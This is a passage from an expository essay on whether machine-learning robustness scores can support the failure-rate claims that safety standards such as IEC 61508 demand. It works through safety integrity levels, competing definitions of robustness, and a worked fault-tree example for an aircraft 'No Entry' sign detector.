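# Measuring neural-network robustness in operation: machine-learning metrics and the requirements of safety standards

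## Neural networks in safety-critical systems, and the measurement problem

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by automatic training, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by a person. Car makers use neural networks to find pedestrians and lane markings in camera images. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019), a review of 83 papers, describes how researchers and manufacturers have also tried them in aircraft collision avoidance, industrial process control, power grids and medical devices. These are all safety-critical systems, meaning that a failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment.

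Safety engineers want to know how often a safety-critical system that uses a neural network will fail dangerously in use. Machine-learning researchers mostly report how well a network keeps its accuracy when someone alters its inputs. The measurement problem is whether such results can support the claim that safety engineers have to make about dangerous failures.

### Training, testing and labels

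A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). The result goes to the next layer. In a network that processes camera images, the first layer receives pixel values and the last outputs a score for each possible answer, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

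For tasks like this one, developers usually collect a large set of examples and label each with the correct answer. Labels are expensive enough that Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, call labelled data "truly hard currency". The training procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times, one example after another. A modern network can have hundreds of millions of weights. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that the training data specify the intended function only implicitly.

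Developers normally freeze the weights once training ends. Zhang and Li note that the network is then deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Some systems keep training in use (NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System combined both approaches), and those need checks while they run.

Developers measure a network's accuracy by holding back part of the labelled data as a test set and counting how often the network gives the right answer. Suppose it gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right. The standard error of that 99 per cent is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the true accuracy very probably lies between 98.8 and 99.2 per cent. The estimate is precise, but it applies only to images from the same source as the test images and in the same proportions. If all the test images came from sunny motorways, the calculation gives no bound on accuracy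 in snow. The average can also hide failures in a condition that the test set does include. With 50 night images among the 10,000, a network could get every one of them wrong and still score 99.5 per cent.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network meets in use and the data used to train and test it. Borg and colleagues wrote in 2018 that deep networks will inevitably fail to generalise sometimes, and that engineers had no way to analyse when, because they cannot read a reason from the weights.

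Researchers have tried to anticipate the problem by altering test images and counting the network's errors on them. They add noise, blur or artificial fog, or search for a tiny pixel change that makes the network give a wrong answer (an adversarial example). Any such error figure is a robustness score. Robustness is, roughly, a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or conditions change, though researchers and standards bodies do not all define it the same way.

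### From a hazard to a target

Safety engineers consider possible harm before performance. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) illustrates this with an automated car. The system requirement expresses what the designers want, which is for the car to take up the correct lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if another road user, travelling at a legal speed, would then have to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could reach the correct lane every time and still break the safety requirement. In this vocabulary, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and engineers assess the risk from the probability and severity of that harm.

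IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. IEC 61508 sets out a lifecycle, a sequence of work from first concept to scrapping. A pressure vessel example in an overview by IEC (2022) illustrates the early stages.

The team first analyses the hazards and finds that the vessel could burst. From this it derives a precise safety function: a certain valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. To decide how dependable the function has to be, the team estimates how often the harmful event would happen without it, and divides that by the frequency people can tolerate given the event's severity. The result is the required risk reduction, which is 150 for the vessel. In another example from the same overview, an event would kill one person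 about every 10 years. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80 lowers the frequency to about once every 800 years, but doesn't change the severity.

Design and development come next, followed by verification (checking the output of each stage against its requirements), validation of the finished system, installation, and then years of operation and maintenance. Anyone who modifies the system has to go back to the stages that the change affects. The team can gather its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

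IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that has to act no more than once a year, such as a safety valve on a vessel, counts as low demand, and its SIL sets a target probability of failure each time it has to act. For a function that acts more often, or continuously, the target is a failure rate per hour.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction at low demand |
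|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

The risk reduction is the reciprocal of the probability of failure on demand. A risk reduction of 150 therefore allows the valve function to fail about once in 150 demands (a probability of 0.0067), which puts it in SIL 2.

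The strictest hourly figure, 10⁻⁹, corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Across a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, a function that fails at this rate will still fail dangerously about once every three years. Nobody may set a target for a single system below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The draft of the standard's next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps both limits as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. The second edition, of 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

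Three other standards matter for cars and aircraft.

- ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, with four grades from A to D that depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it.
- DO-178C covers software in aircraft, with five levels, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), that fix how much verification the developer must do. Aviation sets its numerical limits on failure separately, for the aircraft and its systems.
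- ISO 21448 deals with hazards in road vehicles that arise with no fault present, for instance when a camera system works exactly as its designers intended and low sun blinds it all the same.

In late 2024 ISO 8800 extended the ISO 26262 approach to machine learning, according to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026).

### Random failures and systematic faults

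Engineers more or less measure failure rates for the hardware in a safety system, but not for everything in the system, although the table may give that impression. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the IEC 61508 definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some process of degradation. The rate of such failures is roughly constant through most of a component's life, so engineers can estimate it from the records of many identical parts and use it in calculations.

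If a valve develops dangerous, hidden faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and maintenance staff test it once a year (every 8,760 hours), the chance that it has already failed rises steadily from zero just after one test to 10⁻⁶ × 8,760, or about 0.0088, just before the next. The valve's probability of failure on demand is the average over the year, which is half of that, about 0.0044. Based on hardware failures alone, the valve would fall in the SIL 2 band, before the team adds the contributions of the sensor and the controller.

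Software does not wear out. It fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or writing it, and it will fail again whenever the same circumstances return. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines such a failure as one deterministically linked to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the trigger may be a particular combination of inputs or a condition in the environment. An identical backup copy does not help, since both copies fail on the same input.

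Failure records of identical parts cannot give a rate for a systematic fault. According to a note in Part 4 of IEC 61508, which a contributor to the System Safety mailing list quotes in *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not those of systematic failures. The standard therefore addresses systematic failures through rigorous processes. Higher safety integrity levels require more demanding methods of specification, design, review and testing, and greater independence for the people who check the work.

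The 2025 IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The same sentence nonetheless lets a team claim that it has achieved the target failure measure for a function, provided it has met all the requirements of the standard. For conventional software, then, a team can claim the failure rate listed in the table beside a safety integrity level by following the prescribed methods, without anyone having measured it. Safety engineers have argued about this arrangement for years. It bears directly on neural networks because it works only as long as the prescribed methods find the faults.

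Some evidence supports the attention given to these faults. IEC's overview cites a British Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44 per cent of the incidents, in design and implementation in 15 per cent, and in installation and commissioning in 6 per cent, so nearly two thirds of the failures originated before the system entered service. The sample is small, but specification faults were the most common, which is a concern for machine learning because a training set leaves the specification implicit.

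When a trained network with frozen weights gives a wrong answer, the failure is systematic. Its hardware can fail at random, but its wrong answers come from the weights, so the same image will produce the same wrong answer each time. However, much of the prescribed rigour depends on code that a person can read. Borg and colleagues conclude that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both of which ISO 26262 requires, do not apply to deep networks. Zhang and Li observed in 2019 that IEC 61508 did not recommend AI techniques at all. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, by contrast, sorts AI software into three classes, roughly by how far established safety methods can handle it. It covers class I on its own and class II only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but provides no such route for class III.

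If the development process cannot justify a safety claim for a network, an alternative is to measure the network's failure rate. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design flaws that cause the failures. The second objection seems right, but the first needs a qualification, because a deterministic fault can still produce failures at a definite rate if its triggers occur at a definite rate. A network that misses every pedestrian who carries a large umbrella will fail often in a wet city and hardly ever in a desert. The randomness is in the weather and the pedestrians, so a failure rate for the network describes the network and its surroundings together.

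### The argument in five steps

The operating domain, which many standards call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs within that domain during real use.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues contrast the failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the most critical systems with the 99 per cent accuracy considered excellent in ordinary machine learning, and say the two differ by several orders of magnitude. The contrast is fair as a warning, but the two figures have different units. A neural network that processes ten camera images a second handles 36,000 an hour, and at 99 per cent accuracy it gets 360 of them wrong. Most of these errors may be harmless, because the next image corrects them or because the mistaken object was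 a tree far from the road, but a few may be dangerous. The accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two kinds, and it comes from test images whose mix may differ from what the network encounters on the road. The argument for a gap between robustness scores and safety requirements generalises from this case.

1. Safety needs evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough in the operating domain. A claim that one network is better than another, or better than last year's, does not meet this need.
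2. Common robustness scores report something else. They give the accuracy of a network under changes that a researcher chose, or the size of the change that it withstands.
3. Converting such a score into a probability of dangerous failure requires the operational profile, since the same network fails more or less often depending on what it meets.
4. In operation, the profile and the labels are mostly missing. A car on the road receives images without correct answers attached, and its makers seldom know how often each condition occurs.
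5. Without a valid measure, a development team cannot tell whether a change to the network has made the system safer. Its robustness score may rise while the rate of dangerous failures stays where it was, or gets worse.

These steps could fail for different reasons. The claim about what safety requires depends on standards and the reasoning behind them, while the claim about what a robustness score measures depends on how the score is defined. The claim that an operational profile is needed is mathematical, so a counterexample could refute it. Profiles and labels are missing in current practice, but cheaper labelling or better monitoring could change that. The conclusion about improvement depends on all of these steps, and on the assumption that no rougher indicator would be enough to compare two versions of the same system. The following sections test each step in turn.

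## What robustness means

Standards bodies, software engineers and machine-learning researchers each define robustness differently, and a network can be robust under one definition but not another. Whether a robustness score can support a safety claim therefore depends partly on the definition used.

### Three definitions

The broadest definition comes from the joint AI committee of IEC and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Its draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical tests for neural networks, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance, measured by a number such as accuracy, "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found much the same wording in several earlier standards, though a 2022 draft replaced "ability"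 with "degree", which makes robustness a quantity to measure. No system can meet the definition as worded because, as Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization*, every network performs worse under some conditions. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems about learning.

Software engineers have used a narrower definition since at least 1990. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, gives it as the degree to which a system or component still works correctly when it receives invalid inputs or operates in "stressful environmental conditions". The correct response to an invalid input is often to reject it and keep running, as a booking program should when it receives the date 31 February. The definition therefore requires a specification that separates valid inputs from invalid ones. A camera network usually has no such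 specification and will produce an answer for any grid of pixels, even when mud covers the lens.

Machine-learning researchers mostly mean that the output stays the same when the input changes a little. Wang and colleagues give the usual formal version, called local robustness. Let F(x) be the answer that network F gives to input x, and let ‖x − x′‖ be the distance between x and an altered input x′ (for images, often the largest change in any single pixel). The network is locally robust at x, for a chosen distance δ, if

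‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies F(x) = F(x′), for every x′.

A similar condition for a picture of a car might be that every rotation by up to 5 degrees still gives the answer "car".

A network that gives more than one answer cannot be locally robust at every input, because some inputs lie close to the border between answers. Suppose a network answers "day" when the average brightness of an image is above 50, and "night" otherwise. Brightening an image from 49 to 51 changes the answer. Leino and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues review, therefore let the network decline to answer in a band along each border. The band is wide enough that two inputs within δ of each other never receive different definite answers.

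The definitions can disagree. For example, a network might get 10 of 100 test images wrong in clear weather and a different 10 wrong after someone adds artificial fog. Its accuracy is 90 per cent both times, so it has maintained its level of performance, even though 20 of its answers have changed between right and wrong. Conversely, a network that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, and keeps doing so however the pixels vary, is locally robust at that image. Testing local robustness requires no labels, because the tester only compares two outputs. This is convenient, but it also means that a wrong answer can pass.

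### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote argue that the rival definitions are versions of one relation with four parts. People call a coffee machine robust without saying more, but nobody could test the claim until they knew which conditions it covered. The *target* is whatever should stay stable, such as a network's accuracy. The *modifier* is the thing that changes, for instance the weather. The *domain* is the range of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. In symbols, target T is robust to modifier M over domain D, with tolerance α, if

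d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α, for every m in D,

where d is the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M) = m comes from the mathematics of causation, and means that someone sets the modifier to m and leaves everything else alone. Sorting an archive into rainy and dry images would not do this, since the rainy images may also be darker.

Suppose a detector finds 96 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather, 95 per cent in rain of 5 millimetres an hour and 92 per cent in rain of 20 millimetres an hour, with the rate falling steadily in between. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, it is robust from 0 to 5 millimetres an hour but not from 0 to 20. With a tolerance of 5 points, it is robust over both ranges. A statement that the detector is "robust to rain" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the range and the tolerance.

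The same scheme shows what each of the three definitions leaves open.

| Definition | What should stay stable | Which changes count | Permitted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Level of performance | Any circumstances | Not stated |
| Software engineering | Correct function | Invalid inputs, stressful conditions | Not stated |
| Machine learning (local robustness) | The answer to one input | All changes up to size δ | None |

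*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reduces the scheme to two practical questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what. The paper also points out that "performance" is ambiguous. When a filter selects videos for children, nearly everything it lets through must be harmless, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shop trying to catch thieves may accept false alarms as long as it misses few thieves. A pedestrian detector could keep its overall accuracy in fog while missing more pedestrians and raising fewer false alarms. A team that had chosen accuracy as the target would call that detector robust.

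Because d is a distance, the formula counts improvements as well as declines, so a detector that did 6 points better in fog would fail a tolerance of 5. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, avoid this with a one-sided version, which requires only that the changes not degrade performance by more than the tolerance. This version seems better for safety.

All conditions in the domain count equally, which matters more for the argument about safety. The formula contains no term for how often each condition occurs, so one rare condition is enough to make the target non-robust. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, and contrast robustness with uncertainty estimation, which weights each condition by its likelihood. A worst-case claim still gives some limit on failures. If the detector misses 4 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and at most 4 percentage points more at any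 rate of rain in the domain, it misses at most 8 per cent in any mixture of those conditions. Calculating this limit doesn't require an operational profile. But the limit is loose where heavy rain is rare, and it no longer applies if the car meets a condition outside the domain.

### When the answer ought to change

A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is locally robust at every input, for any δ. If 5 per cent of the images contain a pedestrian, its accuracy is 95 per cent in both sun and fog. Freiesleben and Grote would call it trivially robust, because the modifier has no causal effect on the target. If the car moves to a city centre where 30 per cent of images contain a pedestrian, the accuracy drops to 70 per cent although no output has changed, so perfectly stable outputs do not guarantee even a stable level of performance.

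Freiesleben and Grote, like Ben Braiek and Khomh, try to exclude useless networks by making good performance under ordinary conditions a necessary condition for robustness. But their formula doesn't imply this condition, because it only limits how far the target moves from its starting point. It is simpler to include the required level of performance in the definition. From here on, robustness means the ability of a system to keep an *acceptable* level of performance when its inputs or conditions change. The constant network doesn't meet this definition if the acceptable level includes finding most pedestrians.

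Some changes to an input also change the correct answer. If a few altered brush strokes turn a 30 speed limit sign into an 80, a network that still outputs 30 is stable but wrong. ISO/IEC's draft handles such cases by distinguishing *stability*, where the output should not vary under specified changes, from *sensitivity*, where it may vary within limits. In one of its examples, a tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that a program that classifies text as positive or negative becomes more confident in "positive", or that its confidence does not fall by more than a set amount.

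Freiesleben and Grote mention an experiment in which stability revealed a defect. Researchers use saliency maps to highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps were robust to the specifics of the network they were meant to explain. A map that barely depends on the network can hardly explain how the network works. Anyone who reports that something is robust therefore has to say whether it should have stayed the same, which cannot be determined from the formula.

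### Accuracy, generalisation, reliability and resilience

Accuracy describes performance on one set of data, while robustness concerns what happens to performance when conditions change. Suppose network A is right on 99 per cent of clear images and 90 per cent of foggy ones, and network B on 85 and 84 per cent. If robustness is judged by the drop in accuracy, B is more robust, because it loses 1 percentage point and A loses 9. A is still more accurate in both conditions. If robustness instead means staying at or above an acceptable level of accuracy, such as 88 per cent, only A is robust to fog.

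Generalisation usually means good performance on new inputs that come from the same source as the training data and in the same proportions. Statisticians call such data *i.i.d.*, for "independent and identically distributed". A network that has memorised its training images fails to generalise even to data of this kind. Some researchers extend the word to inputs from other sources, but Freiesleben and Grote object that these researchers rarely say which sources they mean or how large a drop in performance they would accept.

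*Reliability*, a vocabulary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), gives the standard definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. A network that fails once in every 50 images in any weather can be robust but unreliable. A fragile network can still be reliable if it works in a tunnel where the lighting never varies. Reliability is closer than robustness to what safety engineers need because it concerns failures over time in stated conditions, although it includes harmless failures as well as dangerous ones.

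ISO/IEC documents differ on how robustness relates to reliability. In its introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) cites a quality model in which robustness is part of reliability. Wang and colleagues found the reverse in two other ISO/IEC documents, where robustness includes reliability and resilience. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of robustness assessment (ISO/IEC, 2021), lists robustness, resiliency, reliability and accuracy as separate properties. A supplier who cites "the ISO/IEC concept of robustness" therefore leaves it unclear whether the claim covers failure rates.

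Resilience is broader than robustness in most engineering use. The standard ISO/IEC 9837 (ISO/IEC, 2026) describes it as the capabilities of systems under adversity, and a draft of that standard (ISO/IEC, 2024) included internal faults and the loss of data as forms of adversity. A car that slows down while it restarts a frozen camera is resilient, although its network has not become any better at reading images. Some machine-learning researchers, however, treat the two words as synonyms.

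### Inside and outside the operating domain

ISO/IEC's draft divides robustness according to whether an unusual condition belongs to the system's intended domain. Its main example is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Distant background voices, a cheap microphone and rare technical words borrowed from English all belong to that domain, so they test *in-domain* robustness. Austrian German, which has its own vocabulary and pronunciation, lies outside the domain and tests *out-of-distribution* robustness. A developer who tests the recogniser on Austrian speakers is not promising that it will work for them, but users can learn from the results what to expect if they use it in Austria.

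The three definitions lead to different conclusions about the Austrian case. If robustness means keeping the same level of performance under any circumstances, a fall in accuracy counts against the recogniser. A software engineer could argue that Austrian speech is an invalid input, so functioning correctly would mean declining to transcribe it. Local robustness does not apply, because a recording of an Austrian speaker is not a slightly altered version of a recording of a speaker from Hanover.

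The draft's other example is a speech recogniser intended for a population that is half male and half female, but used where 80 per cent of speakers are men. If it correctly transcribes 90 per cent of men's sentences and 98 per cent of women's, its accuracy is 94 per cent for the intended population and 91.6 per cent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 98) in service. If the rates for men and women were swapped, accuracy would rise to 96.4 per cent in service. Accuracy changes in both cases even though the recogniser processes each voice as before.

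The ISO/IEC draft classifies the changed proportions of male and female voices as an out-of-distribution matter, although both lie within the intended domain. A later clause discusses distribution shift under in-domain robustness. The draft seems to confuse leaving the operating domain, as when the speakers are Austrian, with a change in the operational profile within that domain, as when 80 per cent of the speakers are men. ISO/IEC circulated this text for comment in December 2025, so the final wording may differ.

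A team that knows the accuracy for each group can recalculate the average for any new mixture of those groups without collecting more speech. This works only if the accuracy within each group stays the same. It may change if the men who use the system are older than the men in the test. The team has no accuracy figure for Austrian German, so it needs new recordings.

Freiesleben and Grote describe a further kind of change, in which the relationship between inputs and correct outputs shifts. Dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, but by the end of 2022 they were less common among people infected with newer variants. A network trained on the 2020 cases would base its predictions on an outdated link between these symptoms and the disease.

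The system around a network can also provide robustness that the network lacks. ISO/IEC's draft allows for organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator when the system detects an unusual condition. A telephone service that detected Austrian callers and passed them to a person could maintain its performance without changing its speech recogniser. Testers would then measure how well the service detects unfamiliar speech.

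### Fragility as a gap in the specification

Developers who have described the operating domain properly may not need a separate notion of robustness. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, Pai (2025) argues that failures under disturbed or abnormal inputs stem from an inadequate definition of the domain and of how inputs are distributed within it. On this view, if glare makes a network miss runway signs, the developers should have included glare in the domain at its real frequency and counted those misses with the rest. Pai notes that aviation already treats a lack of robustness in conventional software as a defect in the requirements.

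Pai starts from the probability that a network with frozen weights gives a wrong answer. It is the sum, over all possible inputs, of each input's probability of occurring multiplied by 1 if the network gets it wrong and by 0 if it gets it right. When each wrong answer counts as one error, this sum is the same as the *generalisation error*, the expected share of wrong answers on new inputs. Pai then proposes a measure of "robust generalization" that splits the error in two:

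R = R⁽ʳ⁾ + R⁽ᵍ⁾

Here R⁽ʳ⁾ is the part due to a lack of robustness and R⁽ᵍ⁾ is the rest. Pai does not specify how to calculate R⁽ʳ⁾, but suggests using the relative frequency of the abnormal inputs that lead to failures.

To illustrate that suggestion, suppose a network misses 30 per cent of signs in glare and 1 per cent otherwise, and glare occurs in 2 per cent of images at one airport. Then R⁽ʳ⁾ is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, R⁽ᵍ⁾ is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, and the total is about 1.6 per cent. At another airport, where glare occurs in 10 per cent of images, the total is 3.9 per cent. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the assessment is the same at both airports, because the network's performance drops by 29 percentage points in glare regardless of how often glare occurs.

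Pai's accounting is the right one for a claim about failure rates. A missed sign is equally dangerous whether glare or an unfamiliar typeface caused it, and only the total can be compared with a safety target. Where the team draws the line between normal and abnormal inputs also matters little, because moving it shifts errors from one term to the other without changing the total.

However, the calculation needs a correct domain and correct frequencies. Freiesleben and Grote think that assigning probabilities to the conditions a network will meet in use often makes no sense or requires information that nobody has. They cite a network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. Pai could fairly say that the developers had specified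 the domain badly, but to specify it well they would have had to know about the lighting. A test that deliberately darkened images could have warned them before anyone had measured how dark the clinics were.

Changing one condition at a time can also reveal faults that an average hides. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, describes a network that had learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. If nearly every cow in the operating domain stands on grass, the network's generalisation error is small, and Pai's sum correctly gives a small value. An experimenter who moves the cow to a beach learns how the error will change if the surroundings change, which the sum does not show. This is the best reason to keep robustness as a separate property. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* goes further and rejects measuring robustness through accuracy, on the ground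 that it lacks a theoretical justification. For safety purposes that seems too strong, since wrong answers cause the harm.

Pai's proposal is hardest to apply to deliberate attacks. An airport could record how often glare occurs, but an attacker will look for inputs the network gets wrong and use those. The probability of such inputs then depends on the network's weaknesses and on how many people want to exploit them, and it may rise as soon as one of those people publishes a method. ISO/IEC's draft places adversarial examples within in-domain robustness, which is consistent with Pai's view that abnormal inputs belong in the specification. But the draft gives no frequency for adversarial examples, and nobody can calculate their share of R⁽ʳ⁾ without one.

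## From a system safety target to a requirement on the network

Showing that a system is safe requires evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough in its operating domain. For a neural network, this means deriving a limit on the network's errors from the harm that people will tolerate from the aircraft or car as a whole. Pai attempts this for an aircraft braking system, and claims to be the first to do it systematically. The attempt assumes that software can have a probability of failure, an idea that many safety engineers reject.

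### Whether a network can have a failure probability

Civil aviation controls failures through *quantitative safety objectives* and *development assurance levels* (DALs). A quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event, which engineers set in the safety assessment and divide among the parts of the aircraft. A DAL is a grade of rigour from A to E, like those in DO-178C. Both depend on the severity of the possible harm, so a function whose failure could be catastrophic has a very low permitted probability of failure and the most demanding DAL. But Pai notes that engineers have applied the probabilities only to hardware. DO-178C deliberately excludes them for software, as DO-254 does for the programmable side of electronic hardware, and both standards rely on a strict process to find and correct mistakes.

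Khlaaf rejects such measurements for software, and rejects them for AI as well because developers design how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Adding up the failures of components also overlooks harm caused by interactions between them.

However, Khlaaf is almost as doubtful about the alternative. Static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing give engineers confidence in conventional software, but they either do not transfer to neural networks or have no mature equivalent for them. Khlaaf's own risk framework multiplies a hazard's probability by its severity, but does not specify how to find that probability for an AI system.

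Pai accepts that a network's failures are systematic, but if images arrive with stable relative frequencies, then wrong answers do too. Their probability is the sum that he equates with the generalisation error:

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x), summed over all inputs x

Here y is the correct answer to input x, and 1_f(x) is 1 when the network's answer f(x) is wrong and 0 otherwise. Pr_X(x), the probability that x occurs, represents the operational profile.

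This seems enough to answer the claim that a deterministic program cannot have a failure rate. The same answer applies equally to conventional software, although Pai does not use it there. His *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the smaller failures that could cause it, includes a probability for the network but, following recommended practice, leaves out logic errors in the ordinary program that receives the network's output. Pai acknowledges that including the network departs from convention.

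The equation does not help engineers find the flaw behind a failure, which was Khlaaf's other complaint. Pai does not offer it as a substitute for finding flaws, since he expects the network to need an assurance level as well as a probability. A more serious difficulty is that the probability is defined only while Pr_X is stable. Pai says engineers must consider how long they expect the inputs to stay the same. This is easier for airport signs, which follow a common design, than for city streets. Even when the probability is well defined, it may be unknown, because Pr_X is usually unknown.

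The aviation industry has not settled the matter. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the committee's planned standard for machine learning, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues assess a machine-learning system for runway alignment through arguments from stated premises. Such an argument can include a failure probability but does not have to.

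### From flight hours to a single sign

Pai's example comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). While an aircraft taxis, a forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network checks each image for "No Entry" signs, which mark areas closed to the aircraft. A simple program collects the network's outputs and determines whether a sign is present. If it confirms one, a controller alerts the crew. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

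A missing alert counts as a *minor* failure, which in aviation means a slight loss of safety margin, some physical discomfort for passengers, or slightly more work for the crew. It is only minor because the pilot should see the sign anyway and needs the alert only when distracted. Slides by the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics on a similar sign-reading system show how the demands rise as the pilot's role shrinks. The system needs DAL D if it only announces signs to a pilot in full charge, DAL C if it can also make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and DAL A or B if the aircraft moves on the ground autonomously. All three versions have the same kind of network at their core, so how good the network has to be depends on what the rest of the system does.

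The limit for minor failures is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Dmitriev and colleagues assumed a four-hour flight, which gives the whole alert a limit of 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. Working down the fault tree, they allowed missed signs a tenth of that, a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. They also assumed that an aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs per flight on average, so they halved the allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

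Pai gives this last figure, 2 × 10⁻⁴, "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others. The halving makes sense only if the figure applies to each sign. Two signs, each lost with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, then use up the 4 × 10⁻⁴ allowed for the flight. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ covered a whole flight with two signs, the limit for each sign would be 10⁻⁴.

Pai also corrects the original fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can fail to appear even when every component is switched on and working. Networks typically fail this way, and a check for broken equipment would not detect it.

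### Twelve images and a threshold

The controller waits for 12 successive outputs from the network before acting. This number depends on how fast the aircraft moves and how soon it has to stop. Pai lists a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a detection distance of up to 85 metres. At top speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres before the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. This leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, which is enough time for 12 images at roughly ten a second.

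The program confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore loses the sign when the network misses 7 or more. Pai assumes that the network misses each image with the same probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(sign lost) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

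C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images the network misses. There are 792 ways to miss exactly 7, and with p = 0.1 they contribute 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for 8 to 12 misses bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves some margin.

The threshold matters as much as the network. The same formula gives these results for neighbouring thresholds:

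| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss probability per image that meets 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Probability of losing the sign if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 0.12 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 0.08 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

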